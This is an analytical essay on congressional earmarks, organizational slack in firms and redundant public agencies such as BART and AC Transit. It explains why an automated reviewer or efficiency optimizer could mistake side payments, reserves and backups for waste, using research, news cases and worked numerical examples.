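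Members also found substitutes. *Exit Earmarks, Enter Lettermarks* (Mills and Kalaf-Hughes 2018) describes how members wrote to federal agencies to ask for projects, which left agencies and the president wide discretion over who got them. A president could use that discretion to win votes, but a committee chairman could not. *What did the Earmark Ban Do?* (Gordon 2018) compares areas that had received many earmarks with areas that had received few, and finds that the ban had no effect on competitive federal grants to local governments. This suggests that members did not replace lost earmarks with these grants, though they may have used other channels.

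If the ban did make Congress less productive, it may have done so partly through elections. The St. Louis article presents a model in which voters care about local projects as well as ideology, so candidates compete to deliver projects and have less reason to take extreme positions. Data from after the ban support the model. Such an effect would build up over several elections, and bringing earmarks back would not reverse it in a single year.

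The ban was unlikely to reduce total spending much, because earmarks made up only 1.1 percent of federal spending at their peak in fiscal year 2005. Meyers attributes most of the worsening deficit in those years to tax cuts, wars and benefit programs. Opponents of earmarks, such as the Oklahoma Republican Josh Brecheen, argue that they raise spending indirectly by getting members to vote for larger bills. This is plausible, but comparing budgets before and after 2011 cannot test it well, because Congress also imposed legal limits on spending that year.

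### The return

Democrats restored earmarks in 2021 under new names, "community project funding" in the House and "congressionally directed spending" in the Senate. Members must now publish their requests and certify that they have no financial interest in the projects. They cannot direct money to for-profit companies, which rules out the kind of favor Cunningham sold. Each chamber limits earmarks to 1 percent of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. NOTUS's *Earmarks Are Back. So Are Republican Fights About Them*, from January 2026, reports that House members can make at most 15 requests each and cannot request money for museums or memorials.

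GAO's *Tracking the Funds* (2024) counts 7,233 projects worth $15.3 billion for fiscal year 2023 and 8,098 worth $14.6 billion for 2024. The smallest 2024 projects were $8,000 each, and the largest was about $237 million for a river lock in Tennessee.

There were no earmarks for fiscal year 2025 because Congress gave up on its regular spending bills and in March 2025 extended the previous year's funding. Members lost the projects that the House had already written into its drafts. In the first section's example, a broken promise could make legislators refuse to bargain again, but here more of them requested projects. Roll Call's *Republicans, appropriators dominate House earmarks* found that 49 House Republicans requested no projects for fiscal year 2026, down from 67 a year earlier. Members give up almost nothing by requesting a project, so this does not show that they would still trade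 a vote for one.

The House's 2026 bills contained more than 5,000 projects worth just under $8 billion. Under the new rules, the members who write the bills still have an advantage. Seven of the ten members who secured the most money were Republicans on the Appropriations Committee. Chuck Fleischmann, who chairs the subcommittee that funds river works, came first with $251.4 million, most of it for the same Tennessee lock.

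The final 2026 budget included about $16 billion for more than 8,000 projects, and Congress passed 11 of its 12 spending bills. RealClearPennsylvania's *Earmarks Are Fixing Congress*, an opinion article, credits earmarks with the most successful budget cycle in 30 years. It also says that the one unfinished bill, for the Department of Homeland Security, contained relatively few earmarks. But that bill pays for immigration enforcement, one of the most divisive subjects in Congress, so having few earmarks may have had little to do with the delay.

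The earlier years after earmarks returned fit this argument less well. For fiscal year 2024, Congress passed its spending bills in two large packages even though they contained thousands of earmarks. Shutdowns also follow no clear pattern. During the ban, the government closed in 2013 and for 35 days spanning 2018 and 2019. But it also closed for 21 days spanning 1995 and 1996, when earmarks were allowed, and for 43 days in late 2025, when the earmarks for fiscal year 2026 were waiting in draft bills.

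Some members who disagree about earmarks agree that earmarks can change votes. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, told NOTUS that they seem helpful when the majority is small. Brecheen, who campaigned against them, also thinks they can turn a potential no into a yes. But leaders cannot assume that a member who takes a project will be easier to persuade. Andy Harris, chairman of the House Freedom Caucus, wants to abolish earmarks but still requests them, and had $55.6 million in the House's 2026 bills.

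An earmark can also lose a bill votes. In January 2026 conservatives objected to $1 million that the Minnesota Democrat Ilhan Omar had requested for the Somali community in Minneapolis. Cole worried that the dispute could endanger the whole spending package. Congress removed the project, which may have helped the bill pass.

### What an automated reviewer could learn from the record

Before 2007 a reviewer would often have struggled to find out who had asked for an earmark or where the money was going. Evans notes that even the agencies paying for the projects were sometimes unsure. Now each project has a named sponsor, a recipient, an amount and a written justification. A language model could read all the justifications in a day, look for duplicate projects, and check GAO's data to see which agency is responsible for the money.

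Agencies usually award grants by competition, but Congress names the recipient of each earmark. A reviewer that saw only an agency's files would therefore be likely to mistake an earmark for a grant that an official gave to a favorite without competition. A reviewer that also checked the congressional list would know that elected members chose the recipient and that the agency had no authority to pick someone else.

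The record would also help a reviewer estimate savings properly. GAO explains that earmarked money is part of larger sums that Congress gives to agencies. Canceling a $1 million project may just leave the agency with $1 million to give to someone else. That could still be an improvement if a competition found a better project, but taxpayers would save nothing unless Congress also reduced the larger sum.

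The written justifications are less useful for finding bargains. They explain why a project is a good use of public money, and a sponsor has no reason to add that it was traded for a vote. Brookings' *Earmarks are back* describes an analysis of all 3,007 justifications from 2021. Democrats mentioned a group associated with their party, such as women, young people or an ethnic minority, in 22 percent of their earmarks, while Republicans mentioned one of theirs, such as farmers or military personnel, in 4 percent.

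Because of differences like this, a rule that looks neutral can upset a balance between the parties. The test that DOGE applied to humanities grants would flag many Democratic earmarks. Republicans would lose more if a reviewer began with the most expensive projects. They had 62 percent of the money in the House's 2026 bills but only 38 percent of the projects, so their average project was more than two and a half times as large as the Democrats'. Even if every project the reviewer cut was wasteful, the party that lost more might conclude that the other had cheated.

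A reviewer could try to identify which earmarks won votes by checking how their sponsors voted. In 1987, only 76 House members had highway projects, so a reviewer could have compared them with everyone else. In the House's 2026 bills, 390 lawmakers had projects, which leaves few members for comparison, and those who don't request projects are mostly conservatives who would vote differently anyway. The public record also does not show how a sponsor would have voted without the project. Party leaders may know, because they count votes before bringing up a bill, but publishing their counts would show every member how much a colleague had gained by hesitating.

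Even a reviewer with the leaders' private lists could go wrong by judging projects one at a time. Suppose a bill passes by 225 votes to 205, and 30 of its supporters would vote no without their earmarks. The bill would still pass, by 224 to 206, without any one of those 30 projects, so the reviewer marks them all as unnecessary. Congress could cut any nine of them and still pass the bill, by 216 to 214. Cutting a tenth would produce a tie, which defeats a bill in the House, and cutting all 30 would defeat it by 235 to 195.

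## Slack in companies: what keeps a coalition together and what is idle

Like legislative leaders, a company's managers depend on people who want different things. A sales department may want more products in stock, while the finance department wants less money tied up in them. The political scientist James March argued in "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" (1962) that executives act as political brokers between such groups. He and the economist Richard Cyert developed the idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which also gave organizational slack its standard definition. If they were right, a company's budget contains side payments and reserves that an efficiency optimizer could easily mistake for waste.

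### How a firm works without agreeing on its goals

Cyert and March observed that people have goals but "collectivities of people do not". A firm's apparent goals result from bargaining among its members. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their list of the side payments that hold such a bargain together, which includes authority and company policy as well as money. A business school dean, for example, might win over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy over finance. A few years later, a reviewer might find the school hiring strategy professors while its finance classes are full.

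The dean offers policy concessions instead of money because nobody can write an enforceable contract for most decisions inside an organization. The legislators in the first section also could not pay cash, so they used a local project. But a legislature publishes its budget and votes, while the dean's promise may be unrecorded and remembered by only a few professors.

Side payments do not end the conflict. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in this tradition, describes how firms live with conflicting goals by attending to them one at a time. Managers push for sales until sales are good enough, then turn to costs, so they never have to decide which matters more. Firms also keep rivals apart. Motorola separated two divisions with similar markets because one saw a new technology as an opportunity and the other, older division saw it as a threat. A reviewer who did not know about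 this conflict might suggest merging them.

Politics of this kind can even help a company adapt. Levinthal and Pham (2024), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, simulated firms whose divisions gained power by earning profits. When the market changed, a small shift in power could bring a new coalition and a new strategy. A leader who considered the interests of the whole firm changed course later, because the divisions had already adapted to the old strategy. The advantage of politics disappeared when the divisions' goals conflicted strongly, because the dominant coalition then used its power to protect itself. As simulation results, these findings show only that office politics could be useful under some conditions.

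### Slack in good years and bad

Organizational slack is the resources a firm has beyond what it needs to keep its coalition together. It can build up without anyone planning it. When a firm does well, its income rises faster than the coalition members' demands, and the surplus goes into looser budgets, extra staff and favorite projects.

According to *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (Suzuki, 2013), Cyert and March thought slack stabilized the firm in two ways. In good years it absorbs money that would otherwise lead members to expect more, and in bad years it gives managers something to cut. In the following example, two firms have the same income, and their members will at first accept payments of 90.

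| | Firm with slack | Firm that pays everything out |
|---|---|---|
| Income in a good year | 110 | 110 |
| Regular payments to members | 90 | 110 |
| Loosely controlled spending | 20 | 0 |
| Income in the next, bad year | 90 | 90 |
| Payments members now expect | 90 | 110 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 20 |

In the good year, an auditor would count 18 percent of the first firm's spending as waste and none of the second's. In the bad year, the first firm cuts its slack and keeps everyone, while the second has to break promises.

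This is expensive insurance. If bad years come once every five years, the first firm spends 80 on slack to avoid a shortfall of 20. Unless the loose spending is worth something in itself, this makes sense only if a shortfall does damage worth at least four times its size, perhaps by causing a strike. Keeping the money in the bank would be cheaper, but slack protects the firm partly because it is hard to find, while a union or a shareholder can see a bank balance and ask for a share of it.

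By this definition, a payment that someone requires to stay is not slack, so cutting slack drives nobody away this year, though it leaves less to cut in the next crisis. But telling slack from required payments means knowing the least each member would accept, which members have good reason to hide, as the bluffing legislator did. That minimum can also change over time. After ten years, a department might fight to keep a travel budget that began as a pleasant surprise.

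Slack also gives employees some freedom. Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, describes it as partly hidden reserves that let people escape management's constraints. Employees who value that freedom are unlikely to help a reviewer find it.

### Slack as a failure of control

Many economists would say that a firm with loose spending is simply badly run. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that economists had worried too much about monopolies and tariffs, which typically cost a country well under 1 percent of its income, and too little about firms that fail to get the most out of their resources. He called this failure X-inefficiency.

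Some of the best evidence came from teams that the International Labour Organization sent to factories, mostly in Asia. The teams rearranged workshops, changed work methods and sometimes changed how workers were paid, without buying more equipment. Labor costs per unit often fell by more than 25 percent, and at an Israeli refrigerator plant they fell by 43 percent. In Egypt, one oil refinery had for years been nearly twice as productive per worker as another less than half a mile away. The less productive refinery then improved rapidly under new managers with the same workers. Leibenstein admitted that such cases might not be typical, but savings of this size are hard to explain as a sensible reserve.

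Some of the factories in India and Pakistan had gone back to their old methods when the teams returned a year or more later. Leibenstein took this as a sign that managers lacked motivation, since they had already learned the better methods. Another possibility, based on March's theory, is that the old methods suited foremen or workers whose cooperation the managers needed. Productivity figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

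Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, writes that Leibenstein's article set off a "firestorm of criticism", led by the economist George Stigler. In "The Xistence of X-Efficiency" (1976), Stigler argued that people who seem to be wasting effort are usually pursuing something else they value. An employee who works at an easy pace gets leisure, which is part of what makes the job worth taking. Stigler's argument is close to Cyert and March's, though he was defending the idea that firms minimize costs. It has the same weakness as Chesterton's fence, because a determined defender can find somebody who enjoys almost any inefficiency.

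Free cash flow is the money a company has left after paying for every project worth more than it costs. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) argued that managers should return this money to shareholders but prefer to spend it on growth, which brings them more power and higher pay. Growth also creates senior posts, which companies use to reward middle managers with promotions.

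Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. Demand for oil was falling, so the industry needed to shrink, but companies kept exploring even though estimates of the average return ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents on the dollar. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. When takeovers forced some companies to cut back, shareholders gained more than $17 billion from three mergers. These were captured benefits on a very large scale, and a reviewer would have been badly wrong to treat them as necessary to keep the managers' cooperation.

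Jensen's remedy was debt, because a company can skip a dividend, but its lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it misses an interest payment. Debt therefore removes the money that Cyert and March expected to carry a firm through a bad year. Jensen acknowledged that a thorough test of heavily indebted buyouts would need "another recession", and one began in 1990. The economists Steven Kaplan and Jeremy Stein later found in "The Evolution of Buyout Pricing and Financial Structure in the 1980s" (1993) that only one of 41 large buyouts from the first half of the 1980s had defaulted, compared with 22 of 83 from the second half. They mainly blamed the later deals' high prices and riskier financing. Moderate debt seems to have disciplined companies well before investors took it too far.

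### Why a ratio cannot tell a reserve from a side payment

Researchers usually measure slack from company accounts. In 1981, the management scholar L. J. Bourgeois proposed a set of indicators, which *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* summarizes. By these measures, slack is probably growing if, for example, a company retains more earnings, spends more on administration or has less debt relative to its equity. Researchers also separate unabsorbed slack, such as cash, from absorbed slack, such as excess inventory and support staff.

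A reviewer can see from these ratios that a company has more of something than its competitors, but not why. Suppose a company spends 12 percent of its sales on administration and its competitors spend 9 percent. The same extra 3 percent could pay for experienced staff who can take over in an emergency, a regional office that the company promised to keep when it bought a family firm, or people with nothing to do.

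*Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* tries to separate the two by counting spending as waste only when it can't be explained as deliberate slack. Suppose the cheapest way to make a product takes $60 of labor and $40 of machinery. A firm that spends $75 on labor and $45 on machinery has no provable waste, because it could have started with the cheapest method and deliberately added some of each. A firm that spends $85 on labor and $35 on machinery can't have started with that method, because it has too little machinery. If the best method using $35 of machinery takes $70 of labor, it costs $105, which is $5 more than the cheapest method. The test counts that $5 of the firm's $120 as waste and the other $15 as possibly useful slack.

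Of 597 Danish manufacturers, 472 had no provable waste, but about 464 would have passed the test if they had chosen their mix of labor and machinery at random. The firms did better on a finer measure, because the test could justify 98 percent of the average firm's costs, a share that random choices would rarely match. For Canadian bank branches, however, random choices generally looked more sensible than the real ones. Even a perfect score means only that somebody might have wanted the extra spending, so $15 spent on idle relatives would score the same as $15 spent on trained backup staff.

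Researchers can ask about slack more directly in surveys. Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati asked managers at two multinational companies how badly their department's output would suffer if it lost 10 percent of its staff time or its budget. The answer is close to what an optimizer needs to know, but a manager who suspects that a cut is coming will exaggerate the damage. Cyert and March expected departments to slant information in this way and experienced colleagues to allow for it. An AI reviewer that took budget requests at face value might accept exaggerations that everyone else in the company discounts.

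Spending in a bad year is a better clue to what is idle. If Cyert and March are right, reserves shrink when income falls. An item that survives when managers are cutting everything around it is probably either keeping someone's cooperation or protecting someone powerful. A reviewer that saw only this year's accounts would not know which items had survived earlier cuts.

### The evidence on how much slack is useful

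Cyert and March first expected struggling firms to innovate more, because they had problems to solve. Pitelis (2007), in *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, recounts that the evidence of the time did not support this. Cyert and March therefore suggested that slack also funds innovative projects that a tight budget would rule out.

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied how slack affects innovation in 264 departments of two multinationals. The relationship was an inverted U, with the most innovation in departments that had a middling amount of slack. With too little slack, managers would not risk experiments that might fail, and with too much, they stopped being strict about bad projects.

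If this is right, the effect of a cut depends on how much slack a department starts with. Suppose innovation equals 10s − s², where s is slack. Cutting slack from 8 to 6 raises innovation from 16 to 24, but cutting it from 4 to 2 lowers it from 24 to 16. A company that orders the same cut everywhere will help some departments and harm others. A particular department can't learn from the study which side of the peak it is on, and two companies are a narrow base for a general rule.

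Studies of company profits are more favorable to slack on the whole. In "Slack Resources and Firm Performance" (2004), Francis Daniel and colleagues combined 66 studies and found that firms with more slack tended to perform better. But Cyert and March themselves wrote that "success tends to breed slack", so part of the correlation probably exists because profits create slack. A 2019 meta-analysis by Christina Carnes and colleagues concluded that slack improves performance partly through competitive action, such as launching products, so money that sits idle would not help in this way.

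The relationship between slack and performance also varies in shape. *Organizational slack* followed 529 Taiwanese technology companies from 1997 to 2005 and found a U-shaped relationship, with firms in the middle doing worst. *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments* (2017) followed 951 new manufacturers for nine years and found that spare money helped most where opportunities were few and conditions stable, contrary to the usual view of slack as a buffer against shocks. This research gives little support to an optimizer that applies a single slack target to every company.

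### Toyota after the Aisin fire

Toyota is famous for removing slack. Its just-in-time system delivers parts to the assembly line shortly before workers need them, which keeps little money tied up in inventory. On February 1, 1997, a fire destroyed a factory belonging to Aisin Seiki, which made nearly all of Toyota's brake-pressure valves. Toyota had at most a few days' supply, and within days it had to stop most of its Japanese production.

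"The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire" (1998), by Toshihiro Nishiguchi and Alexandre Beaudet, describes how more than 200 companies helped restart production of the valves, including a sewing-machine maker that had never made car parts of this kind. They began without first negotiating payment or rights to the designs. Toyota's plants were running again in about a week. Toyota later gave its main suppliers bonuses totaling more than $100 million.

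Toyota kept very little spare inventory, but it had a good deal of slack in its relationships with suppliers. It had worked with many of them for decades, and they expected that to continue. A reviewer comparing prices might have recommended replacing some of them with cheaper firms, and would not have seen from the contracts that lending engineers after a fire was part of the relationship.

The fire is not proof that Toyota should have kept more valves, because stocking extra supplies of every part would have cost money every year. The company kept its just-in-time system but later made exceptions. Reuters reported in 2021 that Toyota had required suppliers to hold two to six months of computer chips, a policy it adopted after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. The reserve let Toyota keep building cars early in the global chip shortage, when competitors were closing plants. But the reserve was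 limited, and Toyota cut its planned production for September 2021 by 40 percent.

### Companies that used AI to cut staff

Staff time is the kind of slack that AI makes easiest to remove. *Cut Your Company's Fat but Keep Some Slack*, in strategy+business, describes an office that makes three people share an assistant because he isn't always busy. His time records then look excellent, but nobody can get anything done at short notice.

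Queueing theory shows that waits grow sharply as idle time shrinks. Suppose requests reach an assistant at random and take ten minutes each on average, with a few taking much longer, as is usually assumed. If the assistant is busy half the time, a new request waits ten minutes on average. At 80 percent the wait is 40 minutes, at 90 percent an hour and a half, and at 95 percent more than three hours. An optimizer whose proxy objective is to keep staff busy will approve each of these increases in workload.

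Something like this may have happened at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In July 2025 the bank told 45 customer-service workers that it no longer needed their jobs, after introducing an AI system to answer calls. Their union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized and reversed the decision, conceding that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

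The Swedish payments company Klarna made a larger change: it stopped hiring, let its workforce shrink by roughly 40 percent and heavily promoted its AI customer-service system. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again but kept using AI. Both companies seem to have cut useful capacity, but neither case is evidence of a broken bargain. Companies whose cuts went well were also less likely to make the news.

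It is also hard to know which cuts AI caused. In October 2025 Amazon announced that it would eliminate about 14,000 corporate jobs. It told staff that AI was transformative and that the company needed fewer layers. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now", and blamed the layers that had built up as Amazon grew. His account is close to Jensen's explanation that companies add senior posts so that they have promotions to offer. Some of those posts may be pure waste, but cutting them breaks part of the bargain with employees who stayed for the promise of promotion.

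"Firm Data on AI," published by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues in February 2026, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80 percent reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Models have improved a lot since then, so that forecast may already be too low.

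In all these cases, executives decided what to cut, and AI was at most supposed to take over the work. An AI reviewer that also chose the cuts would need to know what employees did besides the tasks in their job descriptions. Companies can limit the damage by making cuts they can undo. The Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within about a month and could offer the same people their jobs back, while Klarna had to look for new people.

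## Duplicate agencies and backup systems: when overlap is protection

Like spare staff, a second organization that can do the same job is a kind of reserve, but reformers notice it more easily because it has its own managers, offices and budget. American governments have been merging such organizations in the name of efficiency for more than a century. In "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that these mergers could make government less reliable.

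Landau began with his own experience of an emergency landing. Something had gone wrong with the plane's rudder, but the pilot could steer with other parts of the aircraft. Engineers had built on this idea since the 1950s. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed giving the same data to several machines and accepting the majority answer, which made the whole more reliable than any of its parts.

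Landau thought this applied to government too. The US Constitution provides for two legislative chambers, a president who can veto what they pass, courts that can strike it down, and states that do much of the same work as the federal government. Because of this arrangement, one bad decision or failing office seldom makes the whole system fail, though an efficiency expert might object to nearly all of it.

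### The arithmetic of backups

If each unit fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n units fail together is p to the power n. With a 10 percent failure rate, two units fail together 1 percent of the time and three fail together 0.1 percent of the time.

Real units often share a weakness. In the last column below, each unit still fails 10 percent of the time, but 2 of those 10 percentage points come from a single event, such as a flood, that disables every unit at once.

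| Units | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Total failure is a thousand times less likely with four independent units than with one, but only five times less likely if the four units have the shared cause of failure. In that case, adding more units cannot bring the risk below 2 percent.

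The table also shows why some backups are waste. Suppose the risks are yearly, a total failure costs $100 million and each unit costs $5 million a year. With the shared cause, the second unit prevents an average of $7.35 million in losses a year, so it is worth keeping. The third prevents only about $600,000, so it should be cut. It would be a mistake for an optimizer to cut both, or for a manager to defend both because backups are valuable in general.

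Shared causes are easy to overlook. In 1982 a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean lost all four engines after flying through volcanic ash. According to Downer, the aviation industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the warning signs as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too big for it to handle. The backup computer was identical, so it shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. Engineers try to avoid this by designing backups differently from the originals. Experiments suggest that such backups are safer than identical copies, but less safe than the simple arithmetic predicts.

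### Buses and trains across San Francisco Bay

The best-known test of Landau's argument in government is Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems* (1985). The book grew out of a study for the federal transit agency, and *Redundancy in Public Transit* (Bendor, 1980) reported the main findings. Two public agencies carried commuters between Oakland and San Francisco: AC Transit ran buses over the Bay Bridge, and BART, the regional rail system, ran trains through an underwater tunnel. In Washington, D.C., a single agency had taken over the local bus companies and ran both the buses and the new subway.

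The two Bay Area agencies together proved more reliable than either one alone. Two long strikes stopped the buses, and breakdowns and labor disputes stopped the trains. But the agencies were almost completely independent, so trouble at one did not spread to the other. In January 1979, for example, a train fire closed BART's tunnel for more than two months, but commuters could still cross the bridge by bus.

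Two services are, almost by definition, more reliable than one if passengers can switch between them. The more useful finding is that the buses and trains failed independently. A merger might have ended that independence, since a single strike at a combined agency could have stopped both.

Washington's merged system did better than Bendor expected, largely because it used conservative technology. Good equipment can therefore partly substitute for a backup. But its managers gave the old bus system too little support and attention. The comparison covers only two cities, which differed in much more than their number of agencies.

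A companion volume examined the effects of merging BART and AC Transit. In *Redundancy in Public Transit*, Viton (1980) concluded that if both ran for profit, they would deliberately offer different kinds of service and attract more riders. On this view, some of the apparent duplication gave passengers a choice.

The overlap faced a harder test in October 1989, when the Loma Prieta earthquake cut the Bay Bridge and several freeways. Melvin Webber, a Berkeley planning professor, described what followed in Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake*. Drivers used other bridges, and many people took BART for the first time, because its tunnel had plenty of unused capacity. Santa Cruz, which had only one major road over the mountains, was nearly cut off. It was also closer to the epicenter, so the lack of other roads explains only part of its losses.

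The unused capacity was essential. Suppose two lines each have 100 seats and carry 50 passengers. If one line fails, the other can take everyone. If each carries 90, the remaining line has only 10 free seats for 90 stranded people. By the 2013 BART strike, the region was closer to the second case. KQED's *Preparing for the Next Transit Crisis* (2013) reports a warning from SPUR, a local planning group, that the area's transportation systems were already at capacity. An optimizer that filled every empty seat could remove most of the protection without merging any agencies.

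Overlap also has everyday drawbacks. SPUR's *Seamless Transit* (2015) describes agencies that duplicate one another's routes in some corridors and leave gaps in others. In *Is Public Bus Transit a Competitor or a Subordinate to Public Rail* (2023), Drukker and Winston studied bus systems in 94 metropolitan areas, 28 of which also had rail. They found that a rail system significantly raised the cost of running buses, enough to explain a notable share of transit's overall deficit.

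One California senator drafted a bill to merge the Bay Area's 17 transit systems into three or four. Chisholm (1992), in *Coordination Without Hierarchy*, doubted that merging agencies would help much. Two cities that want different things from a shared bus line will still disagree after a merger. Separate agencies can fix some problems by agreement. Seamless Bay Area, a campaign group, reports in *Next steps in the evolution of seamless transit* (August 2026) that the region has made progress since 2021 on free transfers, better-timed connections and a common map. These changes reduce the problems of having many operators and leave the backups in place.

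### When a second unit does harm

The arithmetic assumes that adding a unit doesn't change how the others perform. But people may work less hard when they know someone else is doing the same job. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modeled a political leader who chooses how many agencies to assign to a task, when the agencies have their own preferences and choose how hard to work.

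Two agencies can do worse than one. Suppose an agency catches 80 percent of frauds if it works hard and 50 percent if it does not. Catching every fraud would be worth 10 points to the agency, and working hard subtracts 2 points. On its own, the agency gets 6 points if it works hard and 5 if it does not, so it works hard.

Now suppose a second agency has the same job and the same preferences, and each benefits when either one catches a fraud. If the other agency works hard, the first gets 7.6 from working hard and 9 from taking it easy. If the other takes it easy, the first gets 7 from working hard and 7.5 from taking it easy. Both therefore take it easy, and together they catch 75 percent of frauds, which is less than the single agency caught alone.

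In Ting's model, a second agency helps when the agencies' goals differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one of them shares the leader's goals, because that agency would have done much of the work anyway. A second agency can also be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from the first. An auditor would therefore need to know how committed each agency is to the leader's goals, which its budget does not show.

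The same problem can affect checks on important decisions. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviewing it. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made each one less careful, though the crash alone cannot prove it. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the Department of Veterans Affairs' assurance that its contract cancellations went through several rounds of review.

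Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied similar reasoning to nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials hurried to put more guards at American nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that this could backfire, because each new guard might be working for the terrorists, guards might relax if they expected others to act, and managers who felt safer might take more risks.

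A backup can also fail in a way that destroys what it was meant to protect. Downer imagines an aircraft engine that fails on one flight in ten and explodes in one of every ten failures. The plane can fly on one engine but cannot survive an explosion. With one engine, the chance of disaster is 10 percent. With two, it falls to 2.8 percent, but with four it rises to 3.9 percent because more engines can explode.

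How soon extra guards stop helping depends on how much each one weakens the rest. Sagan's example started with one guard who is 75 percent effective and cut every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points for each guard added. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that other assumptions were at least as plausible. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack.

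| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition takes off 15 percent | Each addition takes off 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard already does harm, while with the smallest reduction even a sixth does not. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was right, and that a larger force might fight harder because its members thought they could win. Bunn suggested measuring performance in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already hold. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated Sagan's argument and found support for two of the three dangers, infiltration and slackening effort. But the simulation relied mostly on Sagan's own hypotheses, so it is weak evidence of what real guards do.

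### Offices that exist because two sides did not trust one

Nobody planned the Bay Area's overlap as a safeguard. Webber admits that planners normally aim for just enough capacity. Adler's volume of *Redundancy in Public Transit* traces the two agencies to rivalry among business districts after the Second World War. Downtown San Francisco, downtown Oakland and the growing suburbs were competing for trade, and all of them saw transit as a way to attract it. Local leaders set up the bus district in 1955 and 1956 and the rail district in 1957. An alliance between the two downtowns was a major reason for the decision to build a tunnel under the bay instead of relying on fast buses.

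The overlap therefore began for political reasons and later became useful protection. A reviewer who discovered only its political origin might have dismissed it as a relic of old quarrels and missed its value in 1989.

The political scientist Terry Moe thought such origins were normal. In "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989), he wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." The groups that win a fight over a new agency know they may lose power, so they bind the agency with detailed rules that their opponents will struggle to change. The losers usually have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for features that will make the agency weaker or easier to challenge.

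Workplace safety is one of Moe's examples. Unions wanted the Labor Department to control the whole program. Business groups thought the department was too close to the unions and wanted independent boards. The law Congress passed in 1970 let the department write the rules and inspect workplaces through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It assigned research to an institute in the health department and appeals against OSHA's penalties to a separate three-member commission.

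The outside commission that hears Labor Department appeals helped to settle a dispute over whom to trust. The statute describes the commission's work but doesn't mention this role, so an efficiency optimizer could reasonably flag the commission as redundant, given that the department has its own judges and lawyers. Moving appeals into the department might save some money, but it would reopen the dispute.

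The settlement may still have been bad. Moe complained that such compromises leave agencies poorly equipped for their jobs. In April 2023 the appeals commission lost the quorum it needs to decide cases, so employers and workers awaiting a ruling had to keep waiting.

Either BART or AC Transit could get a commuter to work, but an OSHA penalty that an employer challenges has to survive both OSHA and the commission. The political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann explored this difference in "Understanding the Challenger Disaster" (1993), a study of decisions at NASA. Suppose two offices each independently approve 10 percent of the bad proposals they see and reject 10 percent of the good ones. If both must agree, only 1 percent of bad proposals get through, but 19 percent of good ones fail. If either office can approve a proposal alone, 19 percent of bad proposals get through, but only 1 percent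 of good ones fail.

A second approval therefore prevents some mistakes of one kind but causes more of the other, and it takes people's time. Xiong, Wang and colleagues found in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* that overlapping agencies raised the cost of complying with regulations for contractors on public-private projects in China. An essay from the Good Science Project describes how DOGE itself added another layer of approval to health research grants in the name of preventing waste.

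### How GAO judges duplication

A 2010 law requires GAO to look for federal programs with duplicative goals or activities and report on them every year. Doran's *Legislative Organization* (2011) notes that more than a dozen agencies share responsibility for food safety, and that eight departments run a total of 80 programs that provide transportation to individuals. Congress has long known about such redundancy and continues to add to it.

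GAO distinguishes between fragmentation, overlap and duplication, which people often confuse. Fragmentation means that more than one agency works on the same broad need. Overlap means that programs have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication means that they provide the same services to the same people. Under these definitions, BART and AC Transit overlapped everywhere they both ran, but duplicated each other only for passengers who could easily use either.

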